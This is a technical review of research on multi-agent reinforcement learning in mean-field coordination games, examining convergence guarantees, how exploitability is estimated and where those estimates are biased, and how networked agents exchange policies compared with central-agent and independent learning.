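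The guarantee does not cover the grid experiments. It requires a learning rate that depends on how rarely agents take each action and reach each cell. On an 8 × 8 grid with five actions, the formula gives a starting rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸, while Benjamin uses 0.1. The theorem also assumes that a single step of movement always makes two different population distributions more similar. This fails on a grid, where two crowds in opposite corners still don't overlap after one step.

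The condition that the game must have only one equilibrium is more revealing for "cluster". Without regularisation, "cluster" has at least 65 equilibria: the 64 single clusters and uniform wandering. Yardim and colleagues need enough regularisation that each update brings any two policies closer together, so only one equilibrium can exist. They note that their results do not allow them to shrink the regularisation bonus to zero, so the equilibrium they find remains different from those of the original game.

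When the population is spread evenly, only the entropy bonus distinguishes one policy from another, and it is largest for a uniformly random policy. Uniform wandering is therefore still an equilibrium, whatever the weight λ. The bonus also makes it a strict equilibrium, because every other policy now earns less. If regularised "cluster" has only one equilibrium, it must be uniform wandering, and a proof that independent learners converge to it would show that they converge to the state with the lowest reward.

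Benjamin notes that when λ is high enough, the only equilibrium has all agents constantly moving about. A calculation like the one for the growth of a crowd suggests a threshold of about 2.5, below which equilibria with an uneven population appear alongside the even one. At that value, an agent that moves at random earns a bonus of 4 per step, four times the largest reward in the game itself. The largest λ Benjamin tried was 1.

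Yardim, Cayci and He (2025), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games*, describe the 2023 guarantee as having "strong regularization bias and poor sample complexity". Their newer results cover repeated games without states, such as choosing a route to work each morning. After T rounds in which each player observes only the payoff of its own choice, the expected exploitability is at most of order

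N^(3/4)/√T + 1/N^(1/4)

apart from logarithmic factors. With 250 players, the first term drops to 0.1 after about 400,000 rounds. The second is 0.25, a quarter of the range of payoffs, however long they play. These figures leave out unknown constants.

The newer guarantee also assumes monotone payoffs, which suit games where players avoid crowds. The paper's examples include roads and the entry servers of the anonymity network Tor. The guarantee does not apply to "cluster".

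### Satisfied with one's own model

Yongacoglu and colleagues ask where independent learners stop changing, rather than whether they reach a Nash equilibrium. An independent learner treats what it observes, such as its own position, as the complete state of a single-agent problem. That model is usually wrong, but Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that the learner's estimates still converge if all agents keep their policies fixed and try every action from time to time. The estimates are then correct for some single-agent problem, but generally not for the one the agent faces.

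The agent can still check its own behaviour by comparing the estimated value of its current policy with the estimated value of the best action in each state it observes. If the difference never exceeds a tolerance ε, the agent counts as satisfied. In a subjective equilibrium, every agent is satisfied in this sense.

In a simple learning rule based on this test, satisfied agents keep their policies and the others may try new ones, even at random. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that the probability of being in a subjective equilibrium approaches one if each agent can also observe the population's distribution and picks from a suitable finite set of policies. They warn that a satisfied agent may still be more than ε short of its best response.

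An agent wandering in "cluster" passes the test. Given enough data, it correctly estimates that all five actions would earn it the same. But it cannot learn from its own experience how much everyone would earn if many agents changed their behaviour together.

A positive tolerance ε makes the even spread harder to leave. When a crowd begins to form, the differences in value are tiny. Agents with this tolerance ignore differences smaller than ε, so the crowd does not grow. Policy mirror ascent has no such tolerance and responds to every difference, including those caused by noise.

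In "target agreement", wandering would fail the test for subjective equilibrium if ε were small and the agent's estimates were good. Subjective equilibrium therefore cannot explain why a population would keep wandering in that game, though poor estimates or slow updates might.

### Coordination failures in small groups

Researchers knew about coordination problems among independent learners long before mean-field games. Yongacoglu and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one from 1998 by Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier. In the penalty game, one of Claus and Boutilier's examples, two players each choose A, B or C and always receive the same payoff. They get 10 if both choose A or both choose C, and 2 if both choose B. They receive a penalty if one chooses A and the other C, and 0 for any other combination.

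Suppose the penalty is 20 and a player's partner is still choosing at random. Actions A and C then each give an average reward of (10 + 0 − 20)/3, or about −3.3, while B gives 2/3. Both players learn to prefer B, and once both choose it, neither gains by switching alone. B has the highest average reward against a random partner whenever the penalty is above 8. Claus and Boutilier found that larger penalties made their learners less likely to reach the best outcomes.

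A 2012 survey of independent learners in cooperative games by Laëtitia Matignon and colleagues calls this problem "shadowed equilibria". The partner's exploration makes the actions that lead to the best equilibrium look bad. The survey also covers the separate problem of choosing between several equally good equilibria. "Cluster" is an example of the second problem. Experience with random partners gives an agent there no reason to prefer one cell to another, though it does not mislead the agent.

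### Exploration and crowding

In larger populations, the amount of exploration can determine whether agreement is possible at all. Suppose each member of a large population repeatedly chooses one of two options, and each option pays the share of the population that chose it. The members learn the two payoffs and use a standard exploration rule, softmax, in which a higher temperature T makes choices more random. If a share x chooses the first option, the population is steady when

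x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2x − 1)/T))

An even split, x = ½, always satisfies this equation. When T is above ½, this is the only solution, so the population cannot agree however long it learns. When T is below ½, the even split becomes unstable and two more solutions appear, one with a majority for each option. The majority is 86% at T = 0.4 and 98% at T = 0.25. This is the same kind of threshold as the critical strength at which the Kuramoto oscillators can synchronise.

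Resetting the Q-table to 10 makes Benjamin's agents explore, because it favours actions they have not tried lately. This happens even though they receive no bonus for exploring and so appear to have a temperature of zero. If this exploration is strong enough, it could keep the population on the random side of a similar threshold.

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such changes of regime by varying the size of a grid and the density of agents on it. The grids ranged from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 cells, and the density from one agent per 32 cells to one per two cells. All agents had to reach the same goal, and each received 1 for arriving and lost 0.005 for every step on the way.

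Yamaguchi measured how often all the agents arrived and how much their temporal-difference errors varied during training. On small, sparsely populated grids, the agents usually succeeded and learning was stable. On large or crowded grids, they almost never all arrived. On grids between these extremes, coordination repeatedly formed and broke down. Yamaguchi attributes the breakdowns to "kernel drift", in which each agent's chances of getting from one state to another shift as the others change their policies.

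These learners are less independent than Benjamin and Abate's. They share one neural network and one store of experience, and differ only by an identification number in their input. An error in the shared network therefore affects all of them, as in central-agent training. When Yamaguchi removed the identification numbers, the three regimes disappeared.

The scoring may also explain some of the decline at high density. An episode ends once the agents' total reward reaches 0.8 times their number. In a large group, this can happen while some agents are still on their way. If the same rule applied during evaluation, large groups would rarely count as successful even when most of their agents had learnt the task.

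In "cluster", agents affect only one another's rewards, never one another's movements, so kernel drift cannot explain why they stay apart. These rewards hardly change while the population is evenly spread.

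## When does low exploitability mean good play, and how well is it measured?

A low exploitability figure can mislead in two ways. Exploitability may truly be low while returns are also low, as in "cluster", or it may be high and the estimate too low. Benjamin and Abate could not calculate exploitability exactly in their grid studies, so they estimated it by training one agent to deviate. Their figures can therefore have either problem.

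### Why the measure works in two-player zero-sum games

Exploitability is best suited to games such as two-player poker, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Let J(x, y) be player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses strategy y. Player 2's payoff is then −J(x, y). Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

J(x, y) ≥ J(x′, y) ≥ J(x′, y′)

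The first inequality holds because player 1 cannot gain by switching from x to x′ while player 2 uses y. The second holds because player 2 cannot gain by switching from y′ to y while player 1 uses x′, so player 1 cannot lose from that switch. Exchanging the roles of the two equilibria gives J(x′, y′) ≥ J(x, y), so the two are equal. Every equilibrium therefore has the same return, v, called the value of the game. J(x′, y) lies between the two equal returns, so it is also v, and a player who uses a strategy from one equilibrium gets the same return against an opponent who uses a strategy from another.

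The argument extends to strategies that are only close to equilibrium. Averaged over the two players, exploitability is

E = ½ [max over x′ of J(x′, y) − min over y′ of J(x, y′)]

The value v lies between the maximum and the minimum. If E is 0.01, the maximum and minimum are 0.02 apart, so strategy x earns at least v − 0.02 against any opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that an evaluator can calculate E without knowing v.

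For *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) wrote code that computes exact exploitability for five zero-sum games, including liar's dice and versions of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. A player can face between 6 and 27 million distinguishable situations in these games, yet one computation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. In 7,000 training runs, four algorithms designed for such games did not reach lower exploitability than three general-purpose methods. When the trained strategies played one another, the general-purpose methods matched or beat the specialised ones, so low exploitability did go with winning.

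Even here, a strategy with low exploitability is safe but not always profitable. In one of the five games, a version of Hex on a 3 × 3 board, the first player can always force a win, so even the second player's worst strategy adds nothing to exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random is the equilibrium strategy, but Timbers and colleagues note that it only ties on average with an opponent who always plays rock. High exploitability can also be uninformative. In their example, a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

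### Where the argument breaks

In the stag hunt, the chain of inequalities fails at its second step. Starting from the equilibrium in which both hunt hares, the first step holds because a hunter who switches to stag drops from 2 to 0. The second step would require that a hunter going for the stag does no better when the other joins in, but the payoff rises from 0 to 5. In a zero-sum game, a player who leaves an equilibrium cannot hurt the opponent, but in the stag hunt, a hunter who leaves the equilibrium in which both hunt the stag loses 3 and lowers the other's payoff by 5.

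Without that step, equilibria can have different returns, so low exploitability does not guarantee any particular return. Strategies from different equilibria are also no longer interchangeable. In "cluster", gathering in the top left corner is perfect play if everyone does it, but an agent that goes there while the others gather in the bottom right is alone and gets 0.

This problem remains even when exploitability is calculated exactly. *Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a set of test games. In one game, which has two beach bars and a reward for being in a crowd, two algorithms ended with the population at different bars. The bars are mirror images, so the choice makes no difference to returns, but *Bench-MFG* advises researchers to show the equilibrium itself because outcomes can differ even when exploitability is similar.

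### How the grid studies estimate exploitability

In the table-based experiments, Benjamin freezes the policies of all agents except one, the deviator. The deviator then learns as usual for 40 cycles while the others keep acting. He subtracts the other agents' mean return over those cycles from the deviator's best return in any one of them. Afterwards he restores the deviator's old policy, and the whole population resumes learning.

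Benjamin and Abate (2024), in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, changed the procedure slightly for agents that use neural networks. They trained the deviator for 50 cycles, then took its best return from 10 further cycles.

The procedure takes a lot of computation. Benjamin repeats it after every second learning cycle in his main experiments, so he simulates 40 cycles of movement to assess two cycles of learning. He says running time limited how long the deviator could train.

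### A deviator that searches too little

If the deviator doesn't find the best response, the estimate is too low. The small step size makes this likely. Even if an action's Q-value is 1 higher than the others', 40 updates raise its probability from 0.2 to only 0.52.

"Target agreement" shows what this means in practice, because a lone agent among wanderers has a lot to gain there by settling on a corner. Suppose the deviator knew the true Q-values of a wandering agent and applied them for 40 updates. In a cell next to a corner, its probability of stepping onto the corner would rise from 0.2 to about 0.5. In the middle of the grid, its probability of heading for a corner would rise by less than 0.01, because a wanderer there rarely reaches a corner soon enough for the reward to count. The Q-values would improve as the deviator learnt to stay on corners, but 40 updates leave little time for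 the improvement to spread inwards. (These figures, like the others for his games in this section, come from the rules and not from Benjamin's experiments.)

The deviator also learns by the independent method whose failure is in question. Freezing the other agents gives it a steady environment, but it keeps the same rough Q-estimates. If those estimates stop the population from improving, they will also stop the deviator from finding the improvement, and the population will look close to equilibrium because its learning algorithm is poor.

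Benjamin acknowledges much of this. He calls it "arguably unsurprising" that exploitability is sometimes unclear and noisy when measured with an independent deviator, since independent agents increase their returns slowly, if at all. He adds that a deviator in a coordination game usually has less to gain, and for these reasons he reports average returns alongside exploitability.

### The best of forty noisy returns

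Taking the deviator's best return pushes the estimate the other way. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 22 steps of a cycle carry 90% of the weight in the return. If Benjamin discounts from the first step of each cycle, as his description implies, a return depends heavily on where the deviator happens to start and which agents it meets. He compares the highest of 40 such returns with an average over 249 agents and 40 cycles, in which these chance effects almost cancel out.

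In "cluster", a wandering agent's return has a standard deviation of about 0.24 across cycles. The largest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. A deviator that learnt nothing would therefore seem to gain about 0.5, although the true exploitability of uniform wandering is exactly zero.

The effect is larger in "target agreement", because starting on a corner raises the return so much. A wandering agent starts on a corner in about one cycle in sixteen, and its return from there averages about 1.6. The best of 40 cycles would therefore usually show a gain of more than 1 even if the agent had learnt nothing. A deviator that had learnt to stay on corners could start a cycle on one and earn about 5, more than the 3.7 that the best policy averages over all starting cells.

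The estimate can be too low if the searcher is too weak or too high because of lucky starts, and the size of each error depends on the game and the state of the population. Luck raises the estimate most when agents wander, so it cannot explain why a wandering population scores low. It has almost no effect once everyone stands in one cell, where every return is close to 10. In the neural version, this upward error is smaller but does not disappear, since the best of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

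### Negative values and differing policies

True exploitability is never negative, but Benjamin and Abate report that their estimates sometimes went "below zero" in the neural experiments, which they attribute to the approximation. An estimate of −0.5, for example, must be at least 0.5 too low.

One likely cause is that the deviator's original policy is no longer among the candidates. In the neural version, the deviator trains for 50 cycles before any of its returns count. If training made its policy worse, the estimate cannot use the original policy's return instead. In the table-based version, the first of the 40 cycles presumably uses the original policy, because agents act before they update.

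The subtraction can also produce negative values when agents follow different policies. The usual definition assumes that everyone follows the same policy, so the deviator's return before training is the same as everybody else's. Independent and networked learners have different policies, and the procedure then measures

(deviator's best return − deviator's current return) + (deviator's current return − others' mean return)

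The first bracket is what this agent could gain by deviating. The second is the difference between its current return and the others' average, which has nothing to do with deviating. In the equilibrium of "cluster" where 245 agents stand in one corner and five in the opposite corner, an agent in the small group has a return of about 2.9, while the others average about 9.8. If the deviator comes from the small group and stays there, which is its best response, the procedure gives about −7 instead of zero.

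Subtracting the others' mean does make sense if every agent could reach the same best return. Suppose 30% of agents in "cluster" have settled in one cell and the rest wander. If travel time is ignored, the settled agents have a return of about 7.9 and the population averages 3.7. The difference of 4.2 is the average gain available across all agents, even though the settled ones could gain nothing. But the quality of the search now depends on which agent deviates, because a settled agent gets 7.9 without learning anything, whereas a wanderer first has to learn that the crowd exists and how to reach it.

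A small average exploitability also does not establish an equilibrium. Yardim and colleagues require exploitability to be zero for every agent, and Benjamin and Abate define an approximate equilibrium by a condition on every agent. Checking that condition requires comparing each agent's best return with its own current return.

### Better searches and what they cost

In small games, the best remedy is to calculate the best response exactly. Magnino and colleagues do this for mean-field games, including an 11 × 11 grid divided into four rooms and random games with up to 400 states. On the 400-state games, several algorithms reached an average exploitability below 0.001 in three to five minutes on one graphics processor. However, the evaluator must know the game's transition probabilities and rewards to do this calculation.

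Benjamin writes that he did not have access to the exact best response, but his simulator contains the rules needed to compute it. Agents in the table-based games do not affect one another's movements and see only their own position, so one can calculate how often each frozen agent visits each cell, and from that the average reward a deviator would get there. Finding the best response is then a single-agent problem with 64 cells and five actions. Value iteration, a standard method, cuts the remaining error by 10% with each sweep over the cells, so 100 sweeps bring it below 0.001. The result covers all possible starting cells and does not depend on chance. This exact calculation is not feasible when policies depend on the whole population distribution, because the deviator's problem then has far too many states.

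For games too large to solve, Timbers and colleagues trained a stronger searcher that combines a neural network with a tree search. It searches many moves ahead and has access to the opponent's policy. Its true average winnings cannot exceed those of the best response, so they give a lower bound on exploitability. In two small games, the searcher won between 86% and almost 100% of what an exact best response would win.

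They also compared it with local best response, an older method for poker. As *OpenHoldem* (2020) explains, that method looks only one action ahead and assumes that both players just check or call for the rest of the hand. In a simplified form of no-limit poker, Timbers and colleagues tested both methods against three weak opponents whose exploitability they could work out exactly:

| Opponent | Share found by the trained searcher | Share found by local best response |
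|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Neither method is reliable alone, but the better of the two found at least 98.9% every time, so it makes sense to use several different searchers and keep the highest result. In the grid games, these could be deviators that start from different agents' policies, start from scratch, or use a larger step size. Benjamin chose a step size of 0.01 because it kept learning stable for the whole population, but a lone deviator among frozen agents may not need such a small step. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of searchers.

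Keeping the highest result also brings back the problem of luck unless the evaluator tests the winner again. When Rudolph and colleagues tuned their algorithms, they picked the best five of 50 settings for each algorithm and game, then ran those five again with fresh random seeds and reported the new results. An evaluator could retest a deviator in the same way. In "cluster", 150 fresh runs of 50 steps each would reduce the typical error in a wandering agent's average return to about 0.02. These runs would take as many steps in total as 15 ordinary cycles.

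A failed search for an exploit is, by itself, weak evidence that none exists. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess agent modelled on AlphaZero, and their searcher learnt to beat an early version but none of the later ones. The final agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5, so opponents that could do better against it than the searcher clearly existed. They think the searcher failed because it never won a game to learn from. Against a Go agent, the searcher always found a winning exploit, but it took much longer when the agent had more time to compute its moves. They therefore suggest measuring an agent's strength by the amount of training needed to find an exploit, which would also help in interpreting a failed search. The grid studies could similarly report the deviator's gain after 40, 100 and 400 updates. If the gain were still rising at 400, the search would be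 unfinished.

Such searches can take a lot of computation. The chess and Go experiments ran for one day on 64 specialised processors for playing and four for learning. In Leduc poker, a small game, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds and the trained search took 150 seconds, about five million times as long. Timbers and colleagues see little reason to approximate when an exact answer is feasible.

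### What perfect measurement would change

If agents in "cluster" wander uniformly, exploitability would be zero even if measured perfectly. It is less certain that Benjamin's independent learners are close enough to that state. A tenth of them could have settled in one cell unnoticed, and the true average gain from deviating would then be around 2, after allowing for the walk to that cell. Calculating exploitability exactly from the saved policies would resolve this.

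In "target agreement", whether low exploitability means good play depends on the size of the grid. The table assumes that every agent wanders and that the larger grids, which Benjamin used for the neural experiments, have the same rewards and corner targets as the smaller ones. Returns are out of 10.

| Grid and population | Chance that a given corner is occupied by someone else | Return if an agent walks to the nearest corner and stays | True exploitability |
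|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, 250 agents | 98% | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 16 × 16, 250 agents | 62% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 50 × 50, 500 agents | 18% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 × 100, 500 agents | 5% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On the two smaller grids, a measured exploitability near zero would mean either that the deviator missed an available gain or that the agents were not wandering. On the largest grid, wandering is close to an equilibrium, though for a different reason than in "cluster". The corners are so far away and so rarely occupied that a lone agent gains almost nothing by going to one.

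## How do central-agent and networked training change the outcome?

When all agents wander uniformly, no single agent can gain by changing its behaviour, but a group can. If ten of the 250 agents in "cluster" moved to the same cell and stayed there, each would earn about 0.47 per step instead of 0.27. Many agents have to change their behaviour in the same way at about the same time for the population to leave uniform wandering. In Benjamin's table-based experiments with "cluster", central-agent and networked populations generally reached higher returns than independent learners, whose returns hardly rose.

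Benjamin distinguishes two things that help a population do this. Alignment means that many agents take the same step. Selection means that the step they take is better than most of those available. Independent learners have neither, central-agent training provides only alignment, and networked training can provide both.

### Alignment without selection

In central-agent training, a chance error that makes the first agent go left more often makes all 250 agents do so. The left side of the grid fills up and rewards there rise, so the first agent has a real difference in rewards to learn from at the next update. In "cluster", the direction of the error hardly matters because all cells are equally good places to gather.

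The first agent's updates are no better than anyone else's, but in central-agent training a bad one affects the whole population at once. Benjamin suggests that this is why central-agent populations do not always reach the maximum return. The agents stay together but may keep moving between several meeting places. The population also depends on this one agent. When Benjamin made each update fail with a probability of one half, the central-agent population made no progress in any cycle in which the first agent's update failed, while networked agents could still copy neighbours whose updates had worked.

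### How networked agents exchange policies

One cycle of networked training has four stages:

1. Each agent follows its policy for 500 steps and updates it from its own experience, exactly as an independent learner does.
2. All agents try out their new policies at the same time for 100 steps. Each adds up its discounted rewards, and the total, σ, is its estimate of the new policy's return.
3. Each agent broadcasts its policy and its σ to every agent within a certain radius.
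4. Each agent adopts one policy from those it received and its own.

The probability that agent i adopts agent j's policy is

P(i adopts j) = exp(σⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(σₓ/τ), summed over i and its neighbours

The temperature τ controls how strongly the choice favours high values of σ. An agent that adopts a policy also takes on its σ, so it can pass both on if there is another round. Benjamin's experiments use one round per cycle.

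Suppose that four agents are all within range of one another, and their trials give σ values of 2.5, 2.7, 3.0 and 4.0. The average is 3.05. Each agent then chooses among the same four policies with the same probabilities:

| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts policy A (σ = 2.5) | under 0.01% | 12.0% | 24.9% |
| Adopts policy B (σ = 2.7) | under 0.01% | 14.6% | 24.9% |
| Adopts policy C (σ = 3.0) | under 0.01% | 19.7% | 25.0% |
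| Adopts policy D (σ = 4.0) | over 99.9% | 53.7% | 25.2% |
| Average σ after the round | 4.00 | 3.43 | 3.05 |
| Average number of different policies left | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

At the low temperature, all four agents almost certainly end up with policy D, which gives them both alignment and selection. At τ = 100, the choice is close to random, so the average σ does not improve, and there is a 31% chance that no agent picks D and the best policy is lost.

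Agreement takes longer if the agents are in a row and each can reach only the agents next to it. At a low temperature, A adopts B's policy in the first round, B adopts C's, and C adopts D's. After the second round, A has C's original policy and the others have D's. All four have D's only after the third round. Three is also the diameter of this network, the largest number of links a message needs to cross to get from one agent to another.

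In the neural-network version, Benjamin and Abate write that agents test their new policies, but the printed algorithm has them act on the old ones during the trial. This is probably a slip. If the code also uses the old policies, σ describes the policy from before the update.

### What the trial measures

Selection depends on an accurate σ, but a single trial gives a noisy value. Like the deviator's returns in the exploitability estimates, σ depends heavily on whether the start is lucky. A longer trial would not help, because rewards after the hundredth step can add at most 0.0003 to σ. This may be why Benjamin, who also tried trials of 300 and 1,000 steps, could settle on 100. To reduce the noise, an agent would have to average several separate short trials.

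For agents wandering in "cluster", luck alone gives σ a standard deviation of about 0.24. The highest of 250 such values is typically about 0.7 above the average, even if all the policies are equally good. Suppose the true returns of the new policies have a standard deviation of 0.05. If agents could identify the best policy exactly, they would gain about 0.14 over an average update. By picking the highest σ, they would gain about 0.03. That is still better than copying an arbitrary agent, and small gains can add up over 200 cycles.

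The wandering state is a harder case because every policy has the same expected return there. Differences in σ are due to luck alone, so choosing the agent with the highest σ is close to choosing one at random. Walking to the top left corner and staying there scores no better on average than wandering. But if everyone did it, they would eventually have a return of 10, compared with 2.7 if everyone wandered.

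In "cluster", then, selection can add little to alignment when the population most needs to change. It becomes useful once a crowd starts to form and policies that lead to it score higher. In "target agreement" on the 8 × 8 grid, σ is informative from the start, because an agent that settles on a corner earns far more than one that keeps wandering.

### Guarantees for alignment

The first group of theorems extends Yardim and colleagues' guarantee for independent learners, which bounds how far each agent's policy ends up from the game's only equilibrium, π\*. Benjamin and Abate prove that networked training has a guarantee between those for central-agent and independent learning. The proof starts from a bound on the error after K cycles:

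E ‖π_K − π\*‖₁ ≤ 2Lᴷ + χ/(1 − L) + ξ Σ Lᴷ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ E[Δₖ], summed over cycles k = 1 to K − 1

L is below 1 and measures how much closer each exact update brings any two policies, and χ and ξ are constants. The first term is the remaining starting error, which shrinks with every cycle. The second contains the errors that persist even if all agents share a policy. The third is the error from policy divergence, where Δₖ is the total distance between the agents' policies and a reference policy in cycle k.

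The third term disappears in central-agent training, because Δₖ is zero, and keeps its full size in independent learning. In networked training its size is in between, because agents adopt each other's policies, which leaves fewer distinct policies in the population.

Benjamin shows that agents who choose completely at random among the policies they receive keep the guarantee for independent learning. Random copying reshuffles the policies without favouring any. Some policies disappear in the process, as the last row of the four-agent table shows, but the guarantee does not include any benefit from this.

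If agents do favour some policies, the size of the improvement depends on the network. Suppose that the network is connected and does not change during the exchange, that its diameter is d, and that the temperature is close to zero. Benjamin then estimates that the share of the policy divergence left after C rounds is

f(C, d) = (1 − 1/d)ᶜ if C < d, and 0 if C ≥ d

The gap between the networked and central-agent bounds shrinks in the same proportion. Each round removes about 1/d of the remaining divergence, and after d rounds the highest σ has reached every agent, so all agents have the same policy. For d = 5, the estimated remaining share is 0.80 after one round, 0.64 after two, 0.51 after three, 0.41 after four and zero after five. The sudden drop from 0.41 to zero shows how rough the estimate is before consensus. For the four agents in a row, where d = 3, the estimated shares are 0.67,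 0.44 and zero.

In the experiments, where C is 1, the formula implies that a fully connected population aligns in a single round. With the smallest broadcast radius, a fifth of the grid's diagonal, a message needs at least five links to travel between opposite corners. If agents are that far apart, one round removes at most a fifth of the divergence. But the benefit carries over between cycles, because agents start the next cycle with the policies they adopted. They also move between exchanges and meet new neighbours. Benjamin extends the estimate to changing networks by replacing d with a measure of how long the network takes to link everyone.

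### Why these guarantees do not explain the escape

In this first group of theorems, σ may be any number unrelated to the quality of the policy. The theorems therefore describe alignment without selection, which is why central-agent training does best in them. They also compare upper bounds on error, and a smaller upper bound for one method does not prove that its actual error is smaller.

More importantly, they measure success by closeness to a single equilibrium. In the "cluster" task with enough regularisation, agents at that equilibrium wander uniformly, which is the state with the lowest reward. The theorem would therefore give communicating agents a better guarantee of reaching that state.

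Benjamin acknowledges that the guarantees no longer apply once agents reuse stored samples, as they do in the main experiments. He still expects the ranking to hold, because independent learners' policies still diverge and communication reduces the divergence. But that argument is about how accurately agents approach a given equilibrium. The experiments have no regularisation and many equilibria, and the populations differ in which one they approach. Benjamin's other explanation, that alignment lets a population settle on one of many equally good meeting places, fits this better.

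### When selection beats central-agent training

For networked agents that choose policies by their estimated returns, Benjamin and Abate prove a different result. Let V(π) be the return that agents would have if all of them followed π. Then, after one update,

E[V(π_networked)] > E[V(π_central)]

The proof starts with the N new policies that exist after the local updates. The central agent's policy is an arbitrary one of these, so its expected quality is the average of all N. Networked agents are more likely to adopt policies with higher σ, so the policy they agree on has an above-average σ, or the highest σ if the temperature is close to zero. If σ ranks the policies correctly, a higher σ means a higher return.

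The result depends on three assumptions, and Benjamin says that he does not enforce them in the experiments:

| Assumption | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| All agents have the same policy after the exchange. | There is only one round, and nothing ensures that the network is connected. |
| σ ranks policies in the same order as V. | σ comes from one short trial, during which agents follow different policies. |
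| Agents know the population's distribution accurately. This matters only if their policies depend on it. | The table-based policies do not use the distribution. In some neural experiments, agents estimate it from what they and their neighbours can see. |

Benjamin argues that small violations do little harm. Populations with less connected networks should have a smaller advantage, and better policies are still more likely to spread even if they are only more likely, not certain, to get a high σ. This is a good answer to the problem of noise, as the gain of 0.03 in the example above suggests.

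The ranking has a second problem, which this does not solve. An agent measures σ while the others follow their own policies, but V is the return once everyone has switched to that agent's policy, so σ and V can rank policies in opposite orders. In Laurière and colleagues' large-population prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector among cooperators reports the highest σ, but if everyone copies it, they all get 0.

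Benjamin writes that the analysis does not need to distinguish coordination games from others. That is true of the proof, but the assumption about σ excludes games like this one. "Cluster" fits the assumption better, because a policy that leads to the largest crowd usually does even better when more agents adopt it. But the assumption still fails in "Cluster" when everyone wanders, because policies with very different values of V then have the same expected σ.

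### A comparison with independent learners

*Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (Benjamin and Abate, 2025) extends the method to populations whose goal is the highest average return. Agents learn from an estimate of the average reward but still choose policies by individual return, because the population-wide average would be the same for every policy and couldn't be used to choose between them. Individual returns also help with credit assignment, the problem of working out whose actions led to a shared reward. If an agent does something useless while the others do well, it may learn to treat that action as good when it receives only the average reward.

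In coordination games, a single round of exchange is provably enough for networked agents to do at least as well as independent ones, in expectation. The proof assumes that an agent's return depends only on the inherent quality of its policy and the number of agents that follow exactly the same policy. It also assumes that all policies differ after the local updates. Differences in σ must then reflect inherent quality, so replacing a policy with one that has a higher σ raises average quality. It also increases the number of agents with matching policies.

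"Cluster" does not quite fit this definition, because what matters is whether agents end up in the same place. Agents that all follow the same uniformly random policy are perfectly aligned but have the lowest possible return. Agents that take different routes to the same corner can have a return close to 10 even though no two policies match. Benjamin notes that a measure of similarity could replace exact equality, but the published proof does not cover that case.

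In games where agents do better by differing, adopting each other's policies has the drawback of making them more alike. The theorem for these games also assumes that the gain in quality outweighs the loss of variety. Benjamin suggests that agents could stop exchanging policies once the gain no longer outweighs the loss.

### What happens at a fixed temperature

In the main experiments, the temperature rises during training. For a run of 200 cycles, Benjamin's formula gives a starting value of 10⁻¹⁶, which increases tenfold every ten cycles. It is 0.001 at cycle 130, reaches 1 at cycle 151 and ends at 10,000. Agents therefore almost always adopt the received policy with the highest σ for about two thirds of the run, but choose practically at random by the end.

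Benjamin reasons that strong selection speeds up early progress but could do damage later, when the population is near an equilibrium and a poor policy that got a high σ by luck could spread and unsettle it.

To test the rising temperature schedule, Benjamin repeated the experiments with the temperature τ fixed at 100. In "target agreement", networked agents no longer did better than independent ones. In "cluster", their measured exploitability was similar to the independent learners', and at several broadcast radii they still had higher returns. But they did less well than the central-agent population, which they had matched when the temperature rose.

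This change removes nearly all selection among policies, as well as the schedule. Returns lie between 0 and 10, so at τ = 100 the best policy is at most exp(10/100), or 1.11, times as likely to be adopted as the worst. For a typical difference of 0.24 between two wanderers, the ratio is 1.002.

Choosing policies at random also removes most of the alignment between agents. At a low temperature, 250 fully connected agents all adopt the same policy in one round. With random choice, about 158 of the 250 policies survive each round. After 200 cycles of random choice, the policies of two given agents have only a 55% chance of tracing back to the same agent's policy, and even then they will usually have changed separately for many cycles. The experiment shows that networked agents need a temperature low enough for σ to matter, but it cannot show whether they need it for alignment, selection or both.

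A weak preference can compound over many cycles, which may explain the remaining benefit in "cluster". Once a crowd exists, agents that go there might have a return 5 higher than the others. At τ = 100, this makes their policies 5% more likely to be adopted in each cycle. If the difference lasted for 50 cycles, their odds of adoption would grow by a factor of about 12. It is less clear why "target agreement" shows no such benefit, since σ is informative there from the beginning.

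A fixed low temperature would be a better test of the schedule itself. Benjamin also tried fixed values of 1, 10 and 1,000, but the results he presents are for 100. At τ = 1, a policy whose return is 5 higher is 148 times as likely to be adopted, so selection would stay strong throughout.

### Communication, or a choice among 250 updates?

Benjamin and Abate compare their method to evolutionary algorithms, in which candidate solutions with higher fitness leave more copies. They also mention population-based training, in which many neural networks train in parallel and the weaker ones periodically copy the stronger. In both methods the gain comes from producing many candidates and keeping the good ones. Networked agents do this by exchanging messages instead of using a central computer. Candidates in such methods often have separate test environments, but here all 250 agents share one, so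 each agent's score depends on what the others are trying.

The comparison may be unfair to the central agent. In each cycle, the central agent learns from its own 500 steps and produces one update, while the networked population learns from 250 × 500 = 125,000 steps and produces 250 updates. A central computer could also collect all 250 updates, test them and send out the best. If that worked equally well, the advantage of networked training over central-agent training would come from having more updates to choose from, and the network would matter only for robustness and convenience.

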